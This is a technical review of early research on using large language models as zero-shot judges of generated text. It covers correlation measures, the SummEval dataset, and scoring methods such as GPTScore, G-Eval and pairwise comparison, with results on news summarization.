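# Zero-shot evaluation of generated text with large language models: the early evidence

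## What does it mean for an automatic evaluator to agree with people?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by machine. Its main tasks are summarization, translation, story writing, dialogue, and data-to-text generation, which turns a table or database record into a readable description. Since early 2023, many people who build NLG systems have used a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to judge the quality of the output. This LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, receives instructions and a text and returns a score. The evaluation is zero-shot if the prompt contains no scored examples and the model has not been trained for the task.

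Most of the evidence on this method comes from studies in which researchers have the model score texts that people have already rated, then report how well the two sets of scores agree. There are several ways to measure agreement, and they can give opposite answers on the same scores.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* that an NLG task has no single standard answer and that several criteria apply to it at once. A news summary, for example, should include the key information, stay faithful to the article and read well, and many different summaries can do all of that. Human judgement is therefore the usual standard. Because it is slow and expensive, researchers developed automatic metrics long before there were LLM evaluators.

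### Overlap, embeddings and trained evaluators

The oldest metrics in common use compare the output with a reference, an example answer written by a person. BLEU (2002), for years the main metric in machine translation, measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of one or more words) also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE (2004) is the usual choice in summarization. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

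Suppose the reference is "Heavy rain stopped the final on Sunday". The output "Heavy snow stopped the final on Sunday" is wrong but shares six of its seven words with the reference. "A downpour forced the players off before they could finish" is a fair paraphrase but shares only "the", so word overlap ranks it below the wrong output.

Embedding metrics can also give credit for words with similar meanings, such as "downpour" and "rain". BERTScore (2020) uses BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each word in its context into a vector. It then matches every word with the most similar one in the other text and computes a score from the similarities. Trained evaluators such as COMET and BLEURT, both from machine translation, are neural models that learn from human ratings to predict the score a person would give. In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) object that a user with a new quality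 to measure must first collect annotations and then train the evaluator again.

A reference helps little when very different answers are equally good. Two writers who continue the same story opening may share almost no words or events. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well older metrics follow human ratings of short machine-written stories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ROUGE-1 scored 0.01 and BERTScore 0.14. A reference-free evaluator, which needs no reference, at least avoids this problem.

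### Human ratings and the datasets made from them

Human raters usually score one quality at a time, such as fluency or relevance. Papers call this a dimension, an aspect or a criterion. Which qualities are scored depends on the task. Fu and colleagues use 22 dimensions across four tasks. Fluency applies to all four, but only dialogue is scored on whether the system has a likeable personality.

A meta-evaluation dataset is a collection of generated texts with human ratings, used to evaluate evaluators. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual structure. N systems each produce one output for each of M inputs, and each of the N × M outputs has a human score. N ranges from a few to a few dozen, and M from tens to thousands.

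The dataset that comes up most often in this literature is SummEval. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had written of each, 1,600 in all. (Counts vary a little. The table of human ratings in the paper lists 17 systems, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) gives the size as 1,700 summaries from 17 models.) Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

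- coherence, the quality of all the sentences together, and whether they build into an organized whole;
- consistency, whether the source article supports every statement in the summary;
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences;
- relevance, whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest.

A summary can score well on one dimension and badly on another. One summary of an article about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace has its facts right but contains the word "camera" three times in a row. Experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Another summary of the same article averaged 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. A single overall score would hide these differences, so most studies report four correlations on SummEval instead of one.

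The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's scores and revisit large disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert scores to test metrics because the crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. It is a separate question how far any such ratings should be treated as the standard.

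The raters' method also affects which metrics look good. For RealSumm, another summarization dataset, annotators extracted units of content from the reference summary and counted how many appeared in each system's summary. This method favors summaries close to the reference, as ROUGE does. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 for ROUGE-1 on RealSumm, against an average of 0.19 on SummEval, where the raters scored each summary directly.

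### Three correlation coefficients

Write x for the evaluator's scores and z for the human scores of the same texts. Pearson's r measures how close the two come to a straight-line relation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks instead of raw scores, with tied texts each given the average of the ranks they occupy. Kendall's tau is computed from pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the evaluator and the people rank its two texts in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties, tau is (C − D)/(C + D). All three coefficients run from −1 to 1.

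Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations can differ a good deal on the same data. If an evaluator ranks every text correctly but gives all the good ones nearly the same high score, Spearman and Kendall are 1 and Pearson is lower. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, add a single extreme point to a noisy set of invented scores, which raises Pearson to 0.99, while Kendall is 0.82. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same problem with real systems, where outliers among the translations often led to falsely confident conclusions about a metric.

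None of the three correlation coefficients measures whether the scores themselves match. An evaluator that gives every text exactly two points more than people do has a perfect correlation on all three. In most of the studies from 2023, then, "agreement with humans" means that the evaluator puts texts in a similar order to people, even if it gives them different scores.

### Which texts to compare with which

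The larger choice is how to group the scores before computing anything. Let c be any of the three coefficients, and let x with subscripts i and j be the evaluator's score for system i's output on input j. Sample-level correlation takes one input at a time, correlates the scores of the N outputs for it, and averages the M results:

$$\text{sample-level} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((x_{1j},\dots,x_{Nj}),\,(z_{1j},\dots,z_{Nj})\big)$$

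Dataset-level correlation pools everything and computes a single coefficient:

$$\text{dataset-level} = c\big((x_{11},\dots,x_{NM}),\,(z_{11},\dots,z_{NM})\big)$$

System-level correlation averages each system's scores over all inputs and then correlates the evaluator's averages with the human ones. SummEval has 16 summaries for each of 100 inputs, so correlation can be computed within each input (100 coefficients over 16 summaries each), across all 1,600 summaries (one coefficient), or across the 16 system averages (one coefficient).

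A small invented case shows how far apart the results can be. Three systems summarize two documents, A and B.

| | A, system 1 | A, system 2 | A, system 3 | B, system 1 | B, system 2 | B, system 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evaluator score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Human rank, pooled | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Evaluator rank, pooled | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

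The evaluator ranks the summaries of each document in the same order as people do, so Spearman's rho is 1.0 for both A and B, and the sample-level correlation is 1.0. When all six summaries are pooled, rho falls to −7/√(17 × 17.5), or about −0.41, because people preferred the summaries of B and the evaluator preferred those of A. The system averages are 2, 3 and 4 for people and 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 for the evaluator, so the system-level correlation is 1.0.

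The relevant figure depends on the use. Choosing the best of several summaries of one article requires sample-level agreement, and it does no harm if the evaluator is harsher on some articles than on others. Discarding every summary below a fixed score, whatever the article, requires pooled agreement. A developer choosing between two systems can tolerate errors on single texts if they average out.

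The gap also appears in real results, such as those Wang and colleagues report at both levels for SummEval. Averaged over the four dimensions, ChatGPT's best prompt reaches a sample-level Spearman of 0.425, compared with 0.379 for a version of the older metric BARTScore tuned on news summaries and paraphrases. At dataset level, the same BARTScore version reaches 0.387, and no ChatGPT prompt gets above 0.385. That difference is tiny, but ChatGPT's clear lead disappears when only the grouping of the scores changes.

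System-level correlations are much higher than the others. In data that Gao and colleagues collected for their 2024 comparison of measures, GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlate with human scores at about 0.92 between systems and about 0.35 among the outputs of a single system, both averaged over 30 sets of ratings. A reported "0.9 correlation with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it is.

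The names for these groupings are inconsistent. "Summary-level", "input-level" and "group-by-item" all refer to what this report calls sample-level, "global" means dataset-level, and Gao and colleagues use "item level" for a fourth grouping, within one system across inputs. In translation, "segment-level" covers any agreement on single translated segments, however they are grouped. Gao and colleagues complain that some studies never say which grouping they used. Those that do mostly follow the custom of the task. Fu and colleagues used the sample level for summaries, translations and data-to-text, and the dataset level for dialogue. *HypoEval* (2025) also uses the sample level for summaries but pools its stories, because they do not come in batches written from the same prompt.

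Gao and colleagues tested twelve measures of agreement, made by crossing four groupings with three coefficients, on 32 metrics. Pooled Pearson was the best at telling two metrics apart and the most stable. When the researchers split the inputs into random halves and ranked the metrics on each half, the two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.77. The figure was 0.49 for system-level Spearman and Kendall, which is not surprising for coefficients that rest on as few as five averages. Stability is an advantage, but it does not make pooled Pearson the right measure for a user who only compares summaries of the same article.

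### Ties

Older metrics produce long decimals and almost never give two texts the same score, but LLM evaluators tend to answer in round numbers, which makes ties more common. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked GPT-4 to score translations from 0 to 100, and with one of their prompts about 60% of the scores were exactly 95. Human ratings often tie too. The average of SummEval's three expert ratings can take only 13 values, and Gao and colleagues report a tie ratio of 0.67 for consistency and 0.53 for fluency, against 0.10 for coherence. Most of the summaries were consistent and fluent, so they often got the same score on those two qualities.

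Kendall's tau needs a rule for these pairs. The most common version, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

where T_h counts the pairs that tie only in the human scores and T_m those that tie only in the metric's. An evaluator loses by tying two texts that people distinguish, and gains nothing by correctly tying two that people consider equal. Deutsch and colleagues show the effect with six texts whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and makes a single mistake in 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, inventing differences in six pairs where people saw none. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

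If an evaluator gives every output for an input the same score, the correlation for that input is undefined, and researchers usually drop it from the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that they could raise a metric's result substantially by rounding its scores into a few wide buckets. Rounding turned the hard cases into ties, and many of the inputs that contained them dropped out. They propose counting the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly leaves tied. On the six texts above, this gives 0.93 and 0.60.

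Finer scores can also raise a correlation by themselves. When Gao and colleagues sampled several ratings from the same model and averaged them, agreement with people rose on most measures as the number of possible scores grew, but it barely changed with Kendall's tau or at system level. This may explain part of the advantage of any method that averages over ratings.

### Pairwise accuracy

Translation researchers often drop correlation altogether when they compare whole systems. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, reasoned that a metric's most important job is to decide which of two systems is better. For each pair of systems they took the difference in average human score and the difference in metric score, and checked whether the two had the same sign:

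$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{system pairs that the metric orders as people do}}{\text{all system pairs}}$$

Choosing the better system in each pair at random would agree with people about 50% of the time. On 3,344 system pairs, from a collection of 2.3 million human judgements, BLEU agreed with people 74.6% of the time, BERTScore 78.3% and COMET 83.4%. In many of those pairs the systems were nearly equal in quality, so even the human ranking could be due to chance. On the 1,717 pairs where the difference in human judgements was statistically significant, BLEU rose to 88.2% and COMET to 96.5%. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how close the tested systems were in quality, and figures from different sets of systems are not comparable.

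The measure also works with coarse scores. In Kocmi and Federmann's test, GPT-4 gave many outputs a 95, but no two systems tied, because better systems received more 95s and so the averages still differed.

### February to July 2023

Because these tools and datasets already existed, anyone with access to a capable model could test it as an evaluator within weeks, and several groups did so almost at once.

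In February 2023, Fu and colleagues' *GPTScore* scored a text by the probability a language model assigns it after an instruction describing the desired quality. This extended BARTScore, which had used a smaller model's probabilities in 2021. The same month, Kocmi and Federmann asked GPT models to state a score for a translation, a more direct method they named GEMBA. In March, Wang and colleagues applied direct rating to summaries, stories and data-to-text output. OpenAI had not yet released an API for ChatGPT when they began, so they ran their experiments on its public website, between 24 and 27 February and between 17 and 22 March.

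Also in March, *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) focused on one dimension, whether a summary is true to its source. G-Eval, by Yang Liu and colleagues, appeared that month and used GPT-4. The survey *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (2024) lists it under its first title, GPTEval.

Several of these teams claim to have been first. Kocmi and Federmann say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the pioneering effort in using LLMs for quality assessment. Wang and colleagues say they were the first to use ChatGPT as a general NLG metric, and Luo and colleagues say they were the first to explore systematically how it judges factual consistency in summaries. The last two claims are narrow enough that both can be true. Kocmi and Federmann's claim is broader and harder to accept, because *GPTScore* came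 out in the same month.

In May 2023, Chiang and Lee (*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*) gave models exactly the same instructions, texts and questions that human raters had received. They did this for stories and for texts altered to fool another model. By July, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (*LLM Comparative Assessment*) treated direct scoring as existing work and turned to pairwise comparison, in which the model only picks the better of two texts.

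## How does a language model score a text it was never trained to judge?

All of these methods use the probabilities that a language model computes for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The model writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. None of these steps involves judging quality, so each method needs a way to turn the probabilities into a score, and a reason to expect that score to reflect the text's quality.

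Likelihood scoring uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words in the evaluated text. In direct rating, probability-weighted rating, pairwise comparison and error marking, the evaluator asks the model a question and uses its answer. Error marking comes from translation research. The model lists the mistakes in a text, and a formula turns them into a score.

### Likelihood scoring

In GPTScore, Fu and colleagues never ask the model for an opinion. They give it an instruction to write a good text, then measure how probable the evaluated text would be as the response. To score a summary for fluency, the prompt begins "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". The article comes next, then "Tl;dr" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which introduces a summary), then the summary that needs a score. The score is

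$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d,a,S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d,a,S)\big)$$

where h₁ to h_m are the tokens of the evaluated text, d is the description of the task, a is the definition of the dimension and S is the context, such as the source article. T is the template that joins these into a prompt, and w_t is the weight of each token. Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally.

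If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.92 and −1.61, with a sum of −3.22 and a mean of −1.07. A score closer to zero means a more probable text. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.04 here but would give an unmanageably small number for a text of several hundred tokens.

Equal weights still leave a choice between the sum (every weight is 1) and the mean (every weight is 1/m). Each further token adds a negative number to the sum, so long texts score worse. A text of six tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a sum of −4.16, worse than the three-token text's −3.22, even though each of its tokens is at least as probable as the best of those three. Its mean is better, at −0.69 against −1.07. Summaries of the same article can differ a lot in length, and a sum would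 favor the short ones whatever their quality. However, padding can raise the mean. If the three-token text gains a fourth token with a probability of 0.9, its mean rises to −0.83.

The assumption behind the method is that a text that is better in the requested respect is also more probable after the instruction. This is plausible for some faults, since a garbled sentence is improbable after a fluent one and a wrong name is usually less probable than the name in the article. But a good text can also be improbable. An apt paraphrase in unusual words will tend to get a lower probability than a sentence copied from the article.

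The instruction naming the quality to be judged also adds little to the scores' agreement with human judgments, since it only changes what comes before the text. Fu and colleagues ran 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, with and without it. On SummEval, the instruction raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence and from 0.313 to 0.322 for relevance.

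The context S can be the source or a reference, and Fu and colleagues mainly used whichever one the human raters had worked from.

Likelihood scoring is practical because it leaves no answer to interpret, rarely produces ties, and does not require the model to understand a question. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, never produced a usable number when Kocmi and Federmann prompted it to rate translations. With likelihood scoring, versions of GPT-2 reach about 0.40 for coherence on SummEval. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can contain some information about quality even if it cannot produce a usable rating.

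### Direct rating

The obvious alternative is to ask the model for a number. Wang and colleagues took two prompts that Kocmi and Federmann had written for translation and adapted them to other tasks. One asks the model to score a text on one dimension, on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. It defines the dimension and labels both ends of the scale. For the fluency of a summary, 0 means "disfluency" and 100 means "perfect fluency", and the definition covers whether the individual sentences are well written and grammatical. The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with "Scores:", so that a number is the natural continuation. The other prompt has the same structure but asks for one to five stars and ends with "Stars:". Either prompt can include a human reference on an extra line.

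To measure a new quality, a user only has to fill in its name, its opposite and a definition. The translation prompts instead score meaning and grammar together, on a scale from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar).

Kocmi and Federmann tried stars because they suspected that scoring translations might be unnatural for a language model, while star ratings are common in reviews of products and services. They also tested a second 0 to 100 prompt, based on a different scheme for human raters, and a prompt with five quality labels, which they converted to the numbers 0 to 4. All of these prompts rely on the assumption that a model trained on enough text can continue them with a number that depends on how good the text being scored is.

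The model replies in free text, so a program has to find the score in the reply. Often the reply is just a number, but ChatGPT and GPT-3.5-turbo frequently added an explanation, and Kocmi and Federmann then kept the first number. Wang and colleagues use a few simple rules to extract the number from replies such as one that opens with "score: 70" and then describes what the summary covers. Star ratings take more work to extract because two stars could come back as "2", "two", "two stars", "2 stars", a pair of asterisks or a star symbol. When the translation was into Chinese, the rating was sometimes in Chinese characters.

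Taking the first number in a reply as the score is only safe if the score comes before any other number. A reply such as "The summary leaves out 2 of the 3 main facts, so 60" would be recorded as a score of 2. One way to avoid this is to keep replies too short to include an explanation. *LLM Comparative Assessment* cut every reply off after five tokens when it collected direct ratings.

Some replies contain no score, or one outside the scale. Kocmi and Federmann started at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. When they repeated one of their runs at that setting, they got the same answers. After an invalid reply, they raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, then sampled again and kept the first answer within the range. Except with the second 0 to 100 prompt, fewer than 1% of answers were invalid for almost every combination of model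 and prompt, so the resampling hardly affected the averages for whole systems.

A model that gives few invalid answers may still score texts poorly. Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models, mostly answered in the right format, but their ratings were close to random guessing.

Even a good model's answer discards information. At temperature 0, the score is the most probable number, but it doesn't show whether the next number up was almost as probable. At temperature 1, which *LLM Comparative Assessment* used for its direct ratings, the score is one random draw, so a second call on the same text may return a different score.

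### Probability-weighted rating

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) identifies two problems with direct rating. On some tasks, one score dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Models also tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces the ties described earlier. The paper's solution is to use the probabilities of all the possible scores.

The prompt has several parts. It opens with a description of the task that reads like a sheet for human raters, down to a request to keep the document open while reviewing. The definition of the dimension follows. For coherence, it asks for a well-structured summary that builds from sentence to sentence. Then comes the heading "Evaluation Steps:" with nothing under it, and the model writes the steps itself. For coherence it produced three:

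1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers those points in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

These steps become part of the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a short form marked "scores ONLY" that has a blank next to the name of the dimension.

Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, a term that normally refers to reasoning a model writes out about the case it is judging. Here the steps are general instructions, which the model wrote without reference to any particular summary. Because the form allows only a score, the model writes no reasoning about the summary it is rating. The steps can also depart from the definition. In SummEval, covering the key points of the article is part of relevance, yet step 2 makes it part of coherence. In the prompt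 for rating how engaging a dialogue response is, one step calls for a brief explanation of the rating, but the form does not allow one.

The score itself is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose that the model gives two texts these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
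| Text A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Text B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

Direct rating at temperature 0 gives both texts a 3, because that is the most probable rating for each. Weighting each rating by its probability gives A a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 and B a score of 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.7. This method assumes that the spread of the probabilities reflects quality, so that a text whose ratings lean from 3 towards 4 is better than one whose ratings lean towards 2.

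The model also gives some probability to tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of a sentence, so the probabilities of the scores have to be rescaled to add up to 1. A short scale such as 1 to 5 is easier to work with because each score is a single token, while some models split a number such as 85 into two tokens.

When Liu and colleagues did this work, GPT-3.5 returned token probabilities but GPT-4 did not. For GPT-4, they therefore sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 and used the share of answers giving each score as an estimate of its probability. The final score is then the average of the 20 ratings. If text A received twelve 3s, six 4s and two 5s, its score would again be 3.5. This method would not work at temperature 0, because all 20 answers would normally be the same.

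With the probabilities in the table, an average of 20 draws has a standard error of about 0.15 for each text. That is small enough to separate A from B, whose scores are 0.8 apart. But two texts with a similar spread and a true difference of only 0.1 would come out in the wrong order roughly 30% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested what the weighting adds by running the same prompts on SummEval without it. These are the sample-level correlations, averaged over the four dimensions:

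| | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4, unweighted | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.401 | 0.320 |
| GPT-3.5, unweighted | 0.346 | 0.317 |

For GPT-4, weighting raised one coefficient but lowered the other, Kendall's tau. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, which let an evaluator avoid ranking difficult pairs incorrectly.

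The 16 summaries of one SummEval article form 120 pairs. Suppose that whole-number scores put 60 pairs in the same order as people do, put 20 in the opposite order and tie 40, and that the human scores have no ties. Without a correction for ties, tau is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.50. Weighting the scores then breaks the 40 ties, 24 correctly and 16 incorrectly. Tau falls to 48/120, or 0.40, even though most of the newly ordered pairs are in the correct order. Tau-b falls only from 0.41 to 0.40.

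The explanation is reasonable, but GPT-4's gain of 0.012 in Spearman's rho is small, and Gao and colleagues found that finer scores can raise that coefficient by themselves. The case for weighting is stronger with GPT-3.5, where Spearman's rho rose by 0.055 and Kendall's tau did not fall. This suggests that the weighted scores ordered previously tied pairs correctly about as often as the other pairs.

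Weighting can also help a developer choose the best of five summaries when direct rating gives them all a 4. Neither coefficient captures this use well.

### Pairwise comparison

The last method asks the model to compare two texts instead of rating each on a scale. The prompts in *LLM Comparative Assessment* contain the source, two candidate summaries labelled A and B, and a question such as which summary is more consistent. Replacing the word "consistent" changes the dimension being judged. The researchers reasoned that people often find it easier to choose between two texts than to score each one alone, and that language models might too.

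If the model's token probabilities are available, a single call gives both a choice and a degree of confidence. Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities of the answers "Summary A" and "Summary B". Then the probability that A is better is

$$p_{AB} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If P(A) = 0.30 and P(B) = 0.20, for example, the normalized probability of A is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. Dividing by the sum removes the 0.50 that the model gave to all other continuations. Without token probabilities, an evaluator can estimate the same quantity by asking the model several times and counting how often it picks A.

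To turn choices into a ranking, the researchers count any probability above 0.5 as a win and sort the texts by

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\text{comparisons that text } i \text{ wins}}{\text{comparisons that involve text } i}$$

Take three texts, X, Y and Z, and compare each pair twice, once in each order. Every text then takes part in four comparisons. If X wins all of its own, and the model picks whichever of Y and Z comes first, the win ratios are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.25. Y and Z tie because the two contradictory answers cancel out. (How strongly the order of the texts affects the answers is a matter for a later section.)

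A model's pairwise comparisons can be inconsistent. It may rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which gives all three a win ratio of 0.5. The ratio also doesn't reflect how clear each win was, since a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of calls it needs. N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls. For the 16 summaries of one SummEval article, that is 120 calls in one order or 240 in both, compared with 16 for direct rating. Covering all 100 articles on one dimension in both orders takes 24,000 calls instead of 1,600.

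The researchers tried using only some of the comparisons to reduce the number of model calls. With fewer than half of them, never repeating a pair worked slightly better than choosing comparisons at random. They also measured how much the other summaries help to order a given pair. For coherence on SummEval, an open model with 3 billion parameters ordered a pair as people did 68.0% of the time when it compared only those two summaries, and 70.9% when it compared all 16 and the order came from the full ranking. Most of the 240 calls therefore add little if the aim is only to decide between two texts.

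Win ratios also measure only how an article's summaries compare with each other, and more calls to the model cannot change that. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so when all the pairs have been compared, the win ratios for an article average 0.5, however good or bad its summaries are. A ratio of 0.8 means that a summary beat most of its competitors, which may all have been poor. Win ratios therefore cannot be used to discard every summary below a fixed standard.

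### What current models allow

| Method | What the score is based on | Answers needed for N texts | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | Probability of the text's own tokens | None (one pass through the model per text) | Required, for a text the user supplies |
| Direct rating | The number in the reply | N | Not needed |
| Probability-weighted rating | Average over the possible scores | N, or 20N with G-Eval's sampling | Required, unless sampling replaces them |
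| Pairwise comparison | Share of comparisons won | N(N − 1)/2, or N(N − 1) in both orders | Useful but not needed |

The last column matters more now than in 2023, because several of the leading commercial models no longer return token probabilities ("logprobs" in their documentation). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprobs settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The restriction is older than GPT-6. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a GPT-5 series error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

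Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer posting as J_Kvt later reported, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models. According to the reply on Google's forum, 3.X models no longer return logprobs, and this is intended.

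Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes how to call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. This interface ignores requests for logprobs and always returns an empty logprobs field.

Commercial models that return probabilities may still not return the ones needed for likelihood scoring. Google's feature covered the token the model chose and its top alternatives. Those are enough to weight the scores from 1 to 5, but GPTScore requires the probability of every token in a text the model did not write. GPTScore remains practical on models with downloadable weights, where the user can compute any probability directly. Fu and colleagues ran much of their original study on such models.

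Probability-weighted rating is still possible by sampling the model's answer repeatedly, but this can take many calls. Anthropic's compatibility route returns only one answer per call, so G-Eval's 20 samples per text take 20 calls. At that rate, rating fewer than 21 texts takes more calls than comparing every pair in both orders. For the 16 summaries of one article, rating takes 320 calls and pairwise comparison takes 240.

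Scores are also harder to repeat. On Claude 4.7 and later models, the same route rejects any temperature below 1, and OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. G-Eval's sampling requires a temperature of 1 anyway, but Kocmi and Federmann used a temperature of 0 to get the same score every time, which these models don't allow.

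## How well did the first evaluators judge summaries?

Researchers tested these methods mainly on news summaries, and the results vary widely between datasets. On SummEval, ChatGPT's scores agreed with human ratings more closely than those of ROUGE, BERTScore or BARTScore. On NewsRoom, ChatGPT did worse than BARTScore, and on RealSumm it did much worse than simple word overlap.

### SummEval

Wang and colleagues ran four ChatGPT prompts and nine older metrics on SummEval's 1,600 summaries. Averaged over the four dimensions, the prompts reached sample-level Spearman correlations between 0.402 and 0.425. The best older metric, at 0.385, was a version of BARTScore tuned on CNN/DailyMail, the source of SummEval's articles, whereas ChatGPT needed no tuning.

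Likelihood scoring did about as well. Fu and colleagues tested 19 models on a random sample of the data to save on API costs. The best, an open model called Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion parameters, averaged 0.418. Their strongest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, reached 0.417. The average across all 19 models was 0.38, no better than tuned BARTScore on the same sample, so much of the gain came from picking a good model.

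The strongest competing evaluator was UniEval (2022), a version of the language model T5 trained on synthetic examples to judge each dimension by answering a yes/no question. Liu and colleagues found that it averaged 0.474 on SummEval, so G-Eval beat it with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5.

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) used prompts as close as possible to the instructions human raters had received. ChatGPT rated each summary from 1 to 5 on all four dimensions in a single reply, and the correlation between its ratings and the human ratings averaged 0.462 across the dimensions.

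| Evaluator | Tested by | Average Spearman on SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Wang and colleagues | 0.192 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | Wang and colleagues | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | Liu and colleagues | 0.401 |
| GPTScore, best of 19 models | Fu and colleagues | 0.418 |
| ChatGPT, best of four prompts | Wang and colleagues | 0.425 |
| ChatGPT, all dimensions at once | Gao, Ruan and colleagues | 0.462 |
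| UniEval | Liu and colleagues | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | Liu and colleagues | 0.514 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 had the highest Kendall's tau, 0.418, but still often disagreed with the experts. If there were no ties, that tau would mean it put about 71% of the pairs of summaries of an article in the same order as the experts, compared with 50% for guessing.

ChatGPT's lead over BARTScore disappeared when Wang and colleagues pooled all the summaries, but it remained when Gao, Ruan and colleagues did the same. ChatGPT's pooled average in the latter study was 0.459, and no version of BARTScore got above 0.39 in either study. The teams used different prompts and different versions of ChatGPT (one on the public website, the other through the API at temperature 0), so it is hard to say which difference helped.

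Gao, Ruan and colleagues also compared each of SummEval's three experts with the average of all three. At the sample level, the experts' correlations were 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83, compared with 0.46 for ChatGPT. This comparison favors the experts, because each one's ratings make up a third of the average and they had seen one another's scores before the second round. The gap was smaller at the system level, where the correlations were about 0.95 for the experts and 0.86 for ChatGPT.

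### NewsRoom

NewsRoom has human ratings of seven systems' summaries for coherence, relevance, informativeness and fluency. In Wang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's best prompt had an average correlation of 0.504 with those ratings, far above ROUGE-1 at 0.119 and BERTScore at 0.152. But BARTScore reached 0.650 without any tuning on news, and PRISM, a metric based on a paraphrasing model, reached 0.555.

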